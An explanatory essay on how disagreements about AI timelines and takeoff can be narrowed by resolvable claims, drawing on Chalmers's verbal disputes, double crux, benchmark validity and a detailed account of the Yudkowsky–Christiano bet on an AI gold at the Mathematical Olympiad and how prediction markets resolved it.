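# How much disagreement about AI disappears when claims are made resolvable

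## Verbal disputes, cruxes and resolvable claims

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about when it will match human abilities, how suddenly that will happen and how dangerous it will be. Much of the argument uses words such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with several rival definitions) and "takeoff" (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it). A common piece of advice is to argue less in these words and instead make resolvable claims, which are predictions with a date and with criteria by which other people can judge them true or false. One resolvable version of "AI will soon transform the economy" is "Official statistics will show the US economy growing by more than 10% in some calendar year before 2035."

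Several groups have followed the advice in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers with opposed views of takeoff, looked for something to bet on. Generalist forecasters and specialists in AI risk went through their disagreement question by question. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects slower change, issued a joint statement. Precise wording should resolve a disagreement if two people merely use a word differently, and should show where they disagree if they expect different things to happen. Philosophers were trying to tell these cases apart long before anyone argued about AGI.

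### Verbal disputes and how to test for them

The standard example of a verbal dispute comes from William James in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk always stays between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, though they agree about where both were at every moment. He does if "going round" means passing from the squirrel's north to its east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

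In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers generalized the example in *Verbal Disputes*. He defined a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on who is having it. Two people who agree that the man circled some animal, but not on whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, can have a factual dispute over the same sentence. A dispute can also be partly verbal, when the parties both mean and expect different things. Agreement can be merely verbal too, when two people assent to a sentence only because they read it differently.

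The obvious remedy is to ask both sides for definitions. Chalmers thinks this often fails, because people can use a word competently without being able to define it. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the biologist Linnaeus may agree on every fact about whales, and neither need have a definition of "fish" to offer. So Chalmers proposes a test that works without definitions, the method of elimination:

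1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree, and where that disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, it was wholly verbal, with one exception.

People arguing over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree without using the word "murderer", because they can dispute whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But if people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", it is hard to find anything about Pluto they would still dispute.

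The second step depends on the phrase "part of", which Chalmers explains roughly as follows. Reasonable parties who came to agree that the new sentence is true would also agree that the old one is true, and if they came to agree that the new one is false, they would agree that the old one is false too. A new sentence that fails this condition may be interesting, but it changes the subject of the dispute.

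Questions of the form "What is X?" allow a shortcut that Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one person takes freedom to be the ability to do what one wants, and another takes it to be the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They call these freedom-1 and freedom-2 and stop using "freedom" on its own. If they still disagree, for instance about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, that disagreement was at least part of the original dispute. Asking two people for the probability of "AGI-1 by 2035" and then of "AGI-2 by 2035" applies the same method to forecasts.

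The exception is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", people barred from using it could not state their moral disagreements, even though they would still disagree. He expects such cases to be rare in English and limited to very basic concepts.

Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, gives a more everyday version in "Taboo Your Words", an essay in the online collection Read the Sequences. The name comes from a party game in which players must convey a word without saying it. Albert thinks a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry thinks it doesn't. If neither can use the word "sound", Albert talks about acoustic vibrations and Barry about auditory experiences, and they no longer disagree. Yudkowsky is at least as interested in cases where a shared term hides a disagreement. If a group of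 futurists were asked whether artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, he guesses that half or more would say yes and think they agreed. If they had to describe what they expect to see without using the phrase "artificial intelligence", they might disagree considerably. Most philosophers would have the two sides define their terms, but Yudkowsky would have them avoid the terms and any close synonyms, and describe what they could observe. Such a description is a good start on a resolvable claim.

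Even intelligent people need a procedure for noticing that they mean different things by the same word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) used people's ratings of how similar concepts are, and of which features belong to them, to estimate that at least ten to thirty distinct variants of meaning exist even for common nouns. Participants were unaware of this and tended to assume, wrongly, that others shared their own variant. If that holds for everyday nouns, it would be surprising if people agreed more on what "AGI" means.

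People can also be too quick to call a dispute merely verbal, which is hard to show. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a later philosophical paper, points out that the charge carries a heavy burden of proof because it implies that people who chose their words with care are having a pointless debate. In the elimination test, failing to find a remaining disagreement in an afternoon is weak evidence that there is none.

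### When the word itself is at stake

Some disputes over a word are worth having. Chalmers grants this for contracts, laws and loaded terms. Whether an act counts as "torture", for example, may be a verbal question at one level and still have grave consequences. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, go further and argue that such disputes are very common. They call them metalinguistic negotiations, in which people use a word in competing ways to promote their own usage.

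In Plunkett and Sundell's simplest case, two cooks taste the same chili, and one calls it spicy while the other denies it. They agree on how it tastes. But their kitchen adds no more chili powder to food that everyone calls spicy, so agreeing on the word would also decide whether to add more. In a second case, people on sports radio who all know the racehorse Secretariat's record debate whether he belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. In a third, one speaker says that waterboarding is torture, following the United Nations definition (severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish), and the other denies it, following a former US Justice Department standard that required pain on the level of death or organ failure. Each statement is true in its speaker's own sense. Plunkett and Sundell argue that the speakers still disagree, because each accepts a proposal about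 how to use the word that the other cannot rationally combine with their own view.

Teresa Marques disputes the analysis in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Disputes about AI require only the weaker point that a disagreement can look like a misunderstanding about a word when both sides understand each other but want the word used differently.

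The dispute over whether "AGI" has arrived is a good candidate for a verbal dispute. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6, 2026, referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given no definition and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus was objecting to who gets to set the meaning. That matters because an official verdict that AGI is here can move company valuations, trigger regulation or activate clauses in contracts, as Aguilera Briones (2026) explains in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against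 several families of definition. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under three other families, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labor. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well be out of date. But the definitions will still measure different things as systems improve.

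Two such people can write a resolvable claim by stipulating a meaning for their bet, and the bet will work. But if they disagree about which meaning regulators or investors should adopt, the stipulation won't settle that disagreement.

Barring the word can also uncover a disagreement that no forecast will settle. Early in 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, as Erika Johnson reported for the university. Salvaggio (2026) replied in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that their verdict depends on functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind is a matter of what a system does. Without the word "AGI", the two sides could agree on every text the models produce and every problem they solve, and still disagree about whether any of this takes thought. "Thought" may be the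 next word to bar, or it may be one of Chalmers's basic concepts, which can't be restated in simpler terms. In either case, a forecasting question about next year's models would not settle the disagreement.

### Cruxes

A disagreement that survives the elimination test may still be too large to settle. The usual next move is to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change what a person believes about the larger dispute. The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, an organization that runs workshops on reasoning, built a technique around this under the name double crux. Two people disagree about a statement A, say that middle school students should wear uniforms. They search for a second statement B with these properties:

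- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false.
- The person who rejects A would come to accept it on learning that B is true.

For uniforms, B might be the claim that uniforms blur class distinctions by making it harder for pupils to judge each other's clothes. Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to check. If it is not, the pair start again from B and look for a C.

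The last two conditions nearly match Chalmers's account of one dispute being part of another. Chalmers wanted a test for empty disputes and CFAR wanted a way to have better arguments, but both require that the answer to the new question, whatever it is, determine the answer to the old one. People rarely hold beliefs about AI as firmly as the school example suggests, so in practice resolving a crux changes the probability they give a claim rather than reversing their view. Researchers who study forecasting measure this change and call it "value of information".

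CFAR tells people to clarify terms first, to attach numbers where they can, and to count it as a success if this dissolves the disagreement. *Double Crux*, in the version Duncan Sabien wrote for CFAR's handbook, shows why numbers matter by retelling a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent found that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report meant anything from 20% to 80% by it, so their agreement about the probability was only verbal.

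The handbook also has a step called "resonate". After finding a candidate B, both people imagine it settled each way and check whether their view of A would really change. This step exists because people misjudge their own reasons. Sabien says a session can end with the pair settling B and one of them finding that their belief in A has not shifted. He also says that no one has formally studied the technique yet, so the case for it rests on the experience of the people who teach it.

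### From a belief to a question with rules

Operationalization means replacing a loosely worded claim with a resolvable one. The result is a question with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome of a forecasting question or a bet. These rules specify which source counts, what the deadline is, and how to handle borderline cases. Good criteria let two strangers reach the same verdict even if they dislike each other.

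Making a claim resolvable does not guarantee that the verdict settles what people care about. Most questions about AI rely on a measurable proxy for that, such as a benchmark score. Psychologists have long worried about proxies because they cannot observe personality directly. In the 1950s, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard account of the problem, in which a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to AI, since a score on a particular mathematics benchmark matters to policymakers only as an estimate of an ability. The paper proposes combining many benchmarks so that their individual errors average out. This does not correct errors that all the benchmarks share, and a bet usually depends on only one benchmark.

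*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it, and a metric that scores the task. These parts fit a forecasting question equally well. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A benchmark can lose validity between the phenomenon and the task, or between the task and the metric. For example, an exam designed to be taken without a calculator uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is little evidence of skill at arithmetic with awkward numbers.

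Bean and colleagues examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, with the help of 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are rough, because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. Even so, citing a benchmark to settle an argument about AI has a fair chance of starting another argument about what the benchmark measures.

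### Three outcomes

When two people turn a dispute into a resolvable claim, one of three things can happen. The disagreement may disappear because it was verbal. They may find a residual disagreement, which is the difference between their probabilities once both answer the same precise question. Or the new question may miss the crux, so that the original dispute continues even if they agree on the new question or one of them turns out to be wrong about it.

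The first two can occur in the same dispute, as in this invented example. Ana gives "AGI by 2035" a probability of 70%, and Ben gives it 20%. They argue before realizing that they define AGI differently. Under Ana's definition (A), AI can do any job that people do at a computer, as well as they do and more cheaply. Under Ben's (B), AI and robots can do every job, including plumbing and nursing, better and more cheaply than people. Each then gives a probability for both definitions.

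| Claim, by 2035 | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI", each in their own sense | 70% | 20% | 50 |
| Definition A | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Definition B | 35% | 20% | 15 |

How much of the original 50-point gap was verbal depends on whose definition Ana and Ben both use. If Ben adopts Ana's definition, his number rises from 20% to 60%, which removes 40 points and leaves 10, so 80% of the gap was verbal. If Ana adopts Ben's definition, her number falls from 70% to 35%, which removes 35 points and leaves 15, so 70% was verbal. Neither choice of definition is the correct one, so the verbal share is best given as a range of 70 to 80%.

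The result also depends slightly on the scale. Comparing log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, gives about 80% by the first route and 66% by the second. The calculation doesn't work for people like Yudkowsky's futurists, who have no gap between them until they spell out what they mean.

The remaining dispute of 10 or 15 points is real. Perhaps Ana expects robots to improve faster than Ben does. They could now look for a crux about robots.

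Suppose they write a different question because it is easy to judge: "By the end of 2028, some AI system will score at least 95% on this published set of written office tasks." Ana and Ben both say 90%. The criteria are clear and the date is near, and anyone who had followed the argument would see the gap between them shrink from 50 points to zero.

Conditional forecasts show how little they have learned. These are the probabilities each would give to definition B if the question resolved yes and if it resolved no. Ana says 36% if yes and 26% if no, while Ben says 21% and 11%. (Both are consistent with their earlier forecasts: 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 26 = 35, and 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 11 = 20.) Whatever happens in 2028, they will still be 15 points apart, so they will have learned something about AI without getting any evidence about which of them is right.

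When two people who were far apart give nearly the same number to a precisely worded claim, a reader who sees only the numbers can't tell whether their disagreement has dissolved or remains about something else. Ana and Ben can find out by restating their original dispute without the word "AGI". If it had been wholly verbal, they would have trouble finding a sentence they disagree about. But they still disagree about whether a robot will be fixing leaks for less than a plumber charges by 2035.

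## Yudkowsky and Christiano: from takeoff speed to a mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano both think that AI will eventually far surpass people and that this could go very badly. In a series of online conversations in 2021, they argued about the period just before that. Christiano expected AI's effect on the world to grow fast, but along trends that people could follow. Yudkowsky expected a fairly ordinary world until some system crossed a threshold, and then an abrupt jump. They spent hours looking for a prediction about the next few years on which they differed, and settled on one about a mathematics competition for high school students.

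### Two pictures of takeoff

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Yudkowsky had already debated takeoff speed with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. At the time, Hanson expected an AI revolution as gradual as the agricultural and industrial ones.

Christiano, too, argued from the history of technology. In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who researches when powerful AI might arrive, he compared AI to computers, airplanes, trains and solar panels. He argued that the first version of an invention is usually poor. The Wright brothers' plane had to get much better before it mattered, and by then a whole industry was improving it. He also argued that sudden large gains happen mostly in fields where few people work, and become rarer as money and talent arrive. Christiano expected AI to attract enormous investment before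 it could take over its own development, so he expected progress at that stage to come in many small steps. His best-known prediction was that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it doubled within a single year.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the Wright brothers. Their machine flew after earlier ones had failed, and nobody could have predicted the date by studying the travel industry. He also doubted that the economy would give much warning, because he thought a car that drives itself in 99% of situations is worth almost nothing and expected regulators to keep half-capable AI out of jobs such as building houses. He thought a sufficiently capable system would then bypass the human economy instead of gradually enlarging it.

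Some of the disagreement was about wording. Christiano had described a slow takeoff as one in which AI changes the world more, and sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from today. It comes sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. That complaint disappears once both sides say what "sooner" is measured from.

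Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about a question that can be stated without the words "slow" and "takeoff", so by Chalmers's elimination test their dispute was not wholly verbal. The question concerned two AI systems, one that could improve itself to vastly superhuman ability in two hours and another that would need two years. Both men agreed that the slower system would exist first. Christiano thought it would come years earlier, because he expected the time required to fall gradually, perhaps by half each year. Yudkowsky did not think it had to come even two years earlier. But nobody could collect on a bet about these systems until the events both men fear were already under way.

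### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted a bet partly because he felt accused of reasoning badly. Yudkowsky kept saying that events surprise people who reason as Christiano does, mainly citing AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano replied that if his way of thinking was so bad, Yudkowsky should be able to win money by betting against him. He offered to bet on the economic value of language models, benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries, or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose.

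Yudkowsky didn't take up the offer. He said that for most quantities over the next three years, he would extend the trend or ask what superforecasters thought, and he expected Christiano to do the same. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Cotra found this hard to accept. She thought that if Yudkowsky expected such forecasters to be badly wrong in the end, he surely disagreed with them about some earlier development.

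Cotra suggested a bet on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and then one on a basket of benchmarks. Benchmark scores tend to improve along a regular trend as models grow, so one can estimate what the next, larger model will score. For the basket, she proposed betting on whether more than an agreed number of benchmarks would break above that trend within two or three years. This suited Yudkowsky's view that something would jump ahead of expectations but that nobody could know what. He said that in 2015 he could not have predicted that it would be Go.

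In the conversation that followed with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky explained why he expected the basket to fail. He was nervous about how Christiano would define a "break". He also imagined that when the two of them looked up the same data, he might point out that AI was taking less and less time to go from matching people at a task to surpassing them, and Christiano would happily bet on that trend continuing. Yudkowsky would then protest, "No that is MY trend", and they would have no bet.

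His other worry was Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. AI developers compete on benchmarks, so he expected benchmark scores to stay on trend even where they no longer reflected the ability they were supposed to measure. He thought people's overall impression of a system's intelligence would be harder to game, but also much harder to bet on. He therefore least expected surprises in the quantities that were easiest to bet on.

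Rival worldviews can share near-term forecasts in this way. As with Ana and Ben's test of office tasks, a benchmark result to which Yudkowsky and Christiano gave the same probability would not show which of them is right about takeoff. Their agreement also does not show that they mean the same thing. Two geologists can make identical forecasts for a volcano over the next year and disagree completely about the next thousand years.

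Christiano accepted this but argued that if the two methods agree about everything before takeoff, then neither has the better track record, and AlphaGo can't count against his. That seems right, and Yudkowsky partly gave way. He rephrased his complaint as a report that he got bad results when he tried to reason like Christiano. He still suspected that Christiano's view would have predicted fewer upward breaks if Christiano had not already seen the data. He suggested that betting would be easier if neither of them could look at a graph and they had to forecast from the values for 2010 and 2011 alone.

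Yudkowsky and Christiano made more progress when they stopped asking for a bet and asked what would make each of them worry about being wrong. Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single AI project passed $50 billion, the world would start to look slightly more like the one Christiano expected. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence might favor Christiano by about 20 to 1. Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever idea helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power.

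Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, would have counted. Christiano checked the original paper and read it as showing a gain of roughly 100 times on English–German translation and 10 times on English–French. He had not expected gains that large and took them as evidence against his view, so the search changed his mind a little before anyone had made a bet. He still thought such gains would shrink as the field grew.

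A bet on future ideas of this kind would have been close to the real dispute, which was largely about whether progress comes from rare insights or from many people making small improvements. But it would have been very hard to judge, because someone would have to decide whether a field was crowded enough for a jump to be surprising, and a company would have to reveal how much computing power the old method needed to match the new one. Yudkowsky suggested that they instead discuss what they expected over the next three years and have someone review the conversation afterwards. Christiano thought this would capture much of the value of betting.

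### From 1% to 8%

The bet they did find came out of online comments in November 2021. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) get six problems, each worth seven points, over two days, with four and a half hours for each day's three problems. The goal of an earlier project, the IMO Grand Challenge, was to build an AI that could win a gold medal.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be at all surprised if the challenge was met in 2024. Christiano put the chance at about 1%. When another commenter pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8% chance of it being met by 2025, Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%". Christiano, after a little more thought, raised his number for 2024 to 2% and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025.

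Christiano next looked through ten years of olympiad papers, imagining how a very impressive automated theorem prover would do on them. Four of the papers still seemed out of reach, four looked tough but possible, and he could picture a machine managing the other two. He had forgotten that four complete solutions are often enough for gold. Some problems that are hard for teenagers can also be solved by routine calculation. He therefore split his forecast in two and repeated both parts a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022).

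| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| The Grand Challenge falls in 2024 | 1%, then 2% | "Would not be surprised" |
| It falls by the end of 2025 | Under 4% | At least 16% |
| An AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 olympiad solves that year's hardest problem | 4% | No number |
| Such an AI wins gold | 8% | 16% |

Christiano set a rule in advance for which problem would count as the hardest, to avoid arguing about it later. It would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In those two cases, it would be problem 3.

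The 4% was the forecast Christiano cared about. He felt confident that the hardest olympiad problems, especially the ad hoc ones that fit no standard method, would be very hard for machines. People who can solve those problems tend to win gold, so a gold medal is a fair proxy for that ability in people. "Unfortunately for machines it looks quite noisy," he wrote in the comments, "and so my probability had to go way up." He admitted that his mechanical rule for picking the hardest problem was noisy too. A commenter who had served on an olympiad jury argued that a specialized program might solve the five easiest problems on the 2015 paper, scoring 35 points, without coming close to solving problem 6, which was combinatorics.

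Both the claim and the probability drifted. Christiano's figure rose from under 4% to 8% within days, although AI had not changed. As he pointed out years later, we can learn something from that revision about his memory of olympiad problems, but little about his ability to forecast AI.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were also forecasting slightly different events. Christiano was forecasting a gold by an AI built before the olympiad it attempted. Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", and gave success on unseen problems from past olympiads as an example of how people might demonstrate it. Christiano discussed this difference in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. He wrote that he would have given about 10% to a version that let an AI attempt the 2025 problems until the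 end of that year. Under that version, 2 of the 8 percentage points between their forecasts came from how the event was defined. He would have gone much higher if an AI could attempt any past olympiad at any time, which might have eliminated the gap.

### Scoring the bet

Christiano proposed a logarithmic score. Each man's credit depends on the logarithm of the probability he gave to what actually happened, so the difference between them depends on the ratio of their two probabilities:

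- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about 1/8 of a bit.

One bit doubles the odds, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold. Without a gold, the observer would give Christiano about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. Readers objected that this update was far too strong for a question neither man had thought much about, and Christiano more or less agreed. He moved the advice about weights to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

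The bet was small for both of them, despite the lopsided stakes. By his own probabilities, Christiano could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. By his, Yudkowsky could expect about 0.05. They would have needed 20 or more such bets for either to expect a doubling. Christiano knew this and wanted a bigger portfolio of bets. He would also have preferred a question on which he was nearer 50% and Yudkowsky held the more unusual view. Yudkowsky thought it would be extremely hard to find anything in the next five years that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%.

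Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Yudkowsky's earlier statements about what would change his mind concerned the $50 billion and $10 trillion projects.

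These figures imply that winning gold at the olympiad was only a weak crux for the takeoff dispute. If Christiano's numbers are consistent, he gave an AI about a 13% chance of gold if a hard takeoff was coming (0.08 × 0.5 / 0.3) and about 6% if not (0.08 × 0.5 / 0.7). Gold was unlikely on either view, though a little less so on Yudkowsky's. The most likely outcome, no gold, should have lowered Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to about 28%, so it would have taught them almost nothing.

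Christiano called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said it revealed little about extending trends, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extend. It also couldn't test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving, and it had little to do with economically important work. He wrote that many other questions were relevant to those matters, "but we weren't able to pick out a disagreement on any of them."

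### Five problems out of six

The last olympiad covered by the bet took place in July 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both models scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, and the olympiad's president confirmed the score. Three former medalists graded OpenAI's answers and had to agree on the scores. Traders on prediction markets had thought a gold that year unlikely.

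The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about such results, pointing out that a team of students would do far better if their leader could give them extra days or hints, or submit only the best of six attempts. He declined to comment on any AI result whose methods the company had not disclosed before the competition. His caution is a good reason not to rank the two companies against each other or against the students.

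It matters less for the bet, because Christiano had posted detailed criteria on Manifold before the results came out. An AI could write many candidate proofs as long as it chose one itself to submit. It had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, it got no partial credit, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems. Christiano would generally accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Both companies reported working within the official time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had solved four problems but needed up to three days for some of them, according to the company's account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

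The event Christiano had given an 8% chance happened, but the one he had given 4% did not. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) classifies that year's problem 3 as number theory and problem 6 as combinatorics, so neither of Christiano's exceptions applies. Problem 6 therefore counts as the hardest, and neither model solved it.

His rule had also mattered in 2024. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) recounts that DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6 that year. Someone who had bet that an AI would solve problem 6 could have claimed a win, although the time limit would have defeated the claim. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 3, which the AI had not solved.

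Christiano's intuition about the hardest problems therefore held throughout the bet, but he still lost because the proxy was as noisy as he had feared. Epoch AI shows that the models were lucky with the problems they got. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The five problems that the models solved in 2025 were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other exam since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below.

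Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 on an American competition in May, so Epoch AI concluded that the gold reflected better reliability and hardly any new ability. On a more typical paper, with two hard problems, the same models might well have missed gold. The 2022 comment about the 2015 olympiad had described nearly this result, including the 35 points and the unsolved combinatorics problem, but its author had in mind a specialized program, and the models that won gold were general language models.

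### One event, several verdicts

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu included a gold medal at the olympiad in a wager they offered to people who expected AGI soon. Several prediction markets also covered the medal, but they did not all resolve the same way after the events of July 2025.

Manifold's market on the Yudkowsky–Christiano bet would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025, two traders still disagreed about whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. One relied on Yudkowsky's phrase about the end of 2025, and the other on Christiano's phrase about an AI built before the olympiad. Christiano told them that only the 2025 olympiad could still count. He later added that if Yudkowsky claimed victory under the other reading, he would not find it crazy, and "we just weren't predicting the same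 event." According to its Manifold page, the market resolved on December 9, almost five months after the announcements. According to a comment under Christiano's original post, it resolved Yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

A second market, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), required a model that at least some outsiders could use. It resolved No on July 29. Its creator relied on MathArena, which had tested publicly available models on the same problems and found none close to gold. A trader pointed to a paper reporting that Google's public model could reach gold with clever prompting. The creator rejected this because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He argued that people who already know the answers can steer a model toward them without meaning to.

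People traded about $1 million on Polymarket, a real-money betting site, on whether any AI would get a gold medal by the end of 2025. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* reproduces the market's terms, which state that condition plainly and then name the IMO Grand Challenge and a prize called the AIMO as the sources for deciding whether it was met. In the last trades, a Yes share sold for 0.1 cents and a No share for 99.9 cents.

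| Market | What counted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on this bet | Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledges success | Yes |
| Manifold, public access | Outsiders could already use the model | No |
| Polymarket | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize recognizes a winner | No at 99.9 cents in the last trades |

Yudkowsky had anticipated this problem in 2021. The Grand Challenge required the developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the olympiad, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a true claim resolve false. He set the condition aside, and Christiano agreed, saying that he didn't care whether the AI was open source. Christiano would have won if they had adopted the Grand Challenge's rules unchanged.

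A person could consistently have given 5% to the Polymarket question and 60% to Christiano's. Traders seem to have understood this by 2026. Polymarket opened a new market for that year with the same two sources, and Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows Yes shares trading at 82 cents before the olympiad. That price was cautious, since two companies had already done it, but it made sense if buyers were worried about the rules.

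### What the gold had to do with takeoff

Christiano had said that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff by about 20 percentage points. The way the gold came about gives some support to each side. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown describing a small team that took "a research idea few believed in" and did what even fewer thought possible, which is how Yudkowsky expects progress to happen. In the same post, Brown also credited years of research and engineering by many people. Google reached the same score in the same week by a somewhat different method, solving one more problem than in its previous result of 28 points. Google's small improvement and the two large companies' simultaneous success look much more like Christiano's picture.

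They had already had this argument about Go. Christiano estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and he attributed this to how little people had previously invested in Go. Yudkowsky answered that people can always find a line through the past that leads to what actually happened. He had predicted that their argument about future surprises would follow the same pattern.

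One side bet that Christiano suggested was closer to their disagreement about how abruptly AI would improve. He gave only a 20% chance that an AI that won gold would solve all six problems, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put more weight on a jump straight past human level. In 2025 the models solved five. That result slightly favors Christiano's view, but the main bet did not take it into account.

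Winning also didn't require a theory of takeoff. One commenter under the 2022 post put the chance of gold at 30%, saying he just had a feeling it would be easier than most people thought. By Christiano's scoring rule, he beat Christiano by almost two bits, twice Yudkowsky's margin. Christiano wrote in 2025 that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That is a reason to trust people who expected fast progress in mathematics, but many of them don't share Yudkowsky's view of how AI development will end.

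In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Yudkowsky suggested that such a proof would fit his predictions better than Christiano's if it came before AI had greatly sped up economic growth. Christiano gave a one in three chance that the proof would come before the world economy was growing steadily at 7% a year.

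Even this test separated them only modestly. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at roughly 40% if the world had about five years left, and 65% if it had longer. Christiano's figure was one in three, so a proof would favor Yudkowsky by between a quarter of a bit and one bit of evidence. Christiano also said that a proof wouldn't surprise him much, since he wasn't sure that formal mathematics had much to do with the economically useful things AI might do.

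A reader who returned to the 2022 post when the market resolved wrote that he had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were." Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed a bet much closer to those models, on whether fast economic growth would come before the end of the world. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He called the bet unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, in which case he would be paid just before the end.

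## Barnett and Besiroglu's bet against short timelines

Cotra had suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on a basket of benchmarks, and Yudkowsky had expected the idea to fail. In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study the pace of AI progress, offered a bet of this kind to anyone who thought dangerous AI was near. Barnett conceded within a year. AI had improved faster than he expected, but he had also chosen benchmarks without looking closely at their contents.

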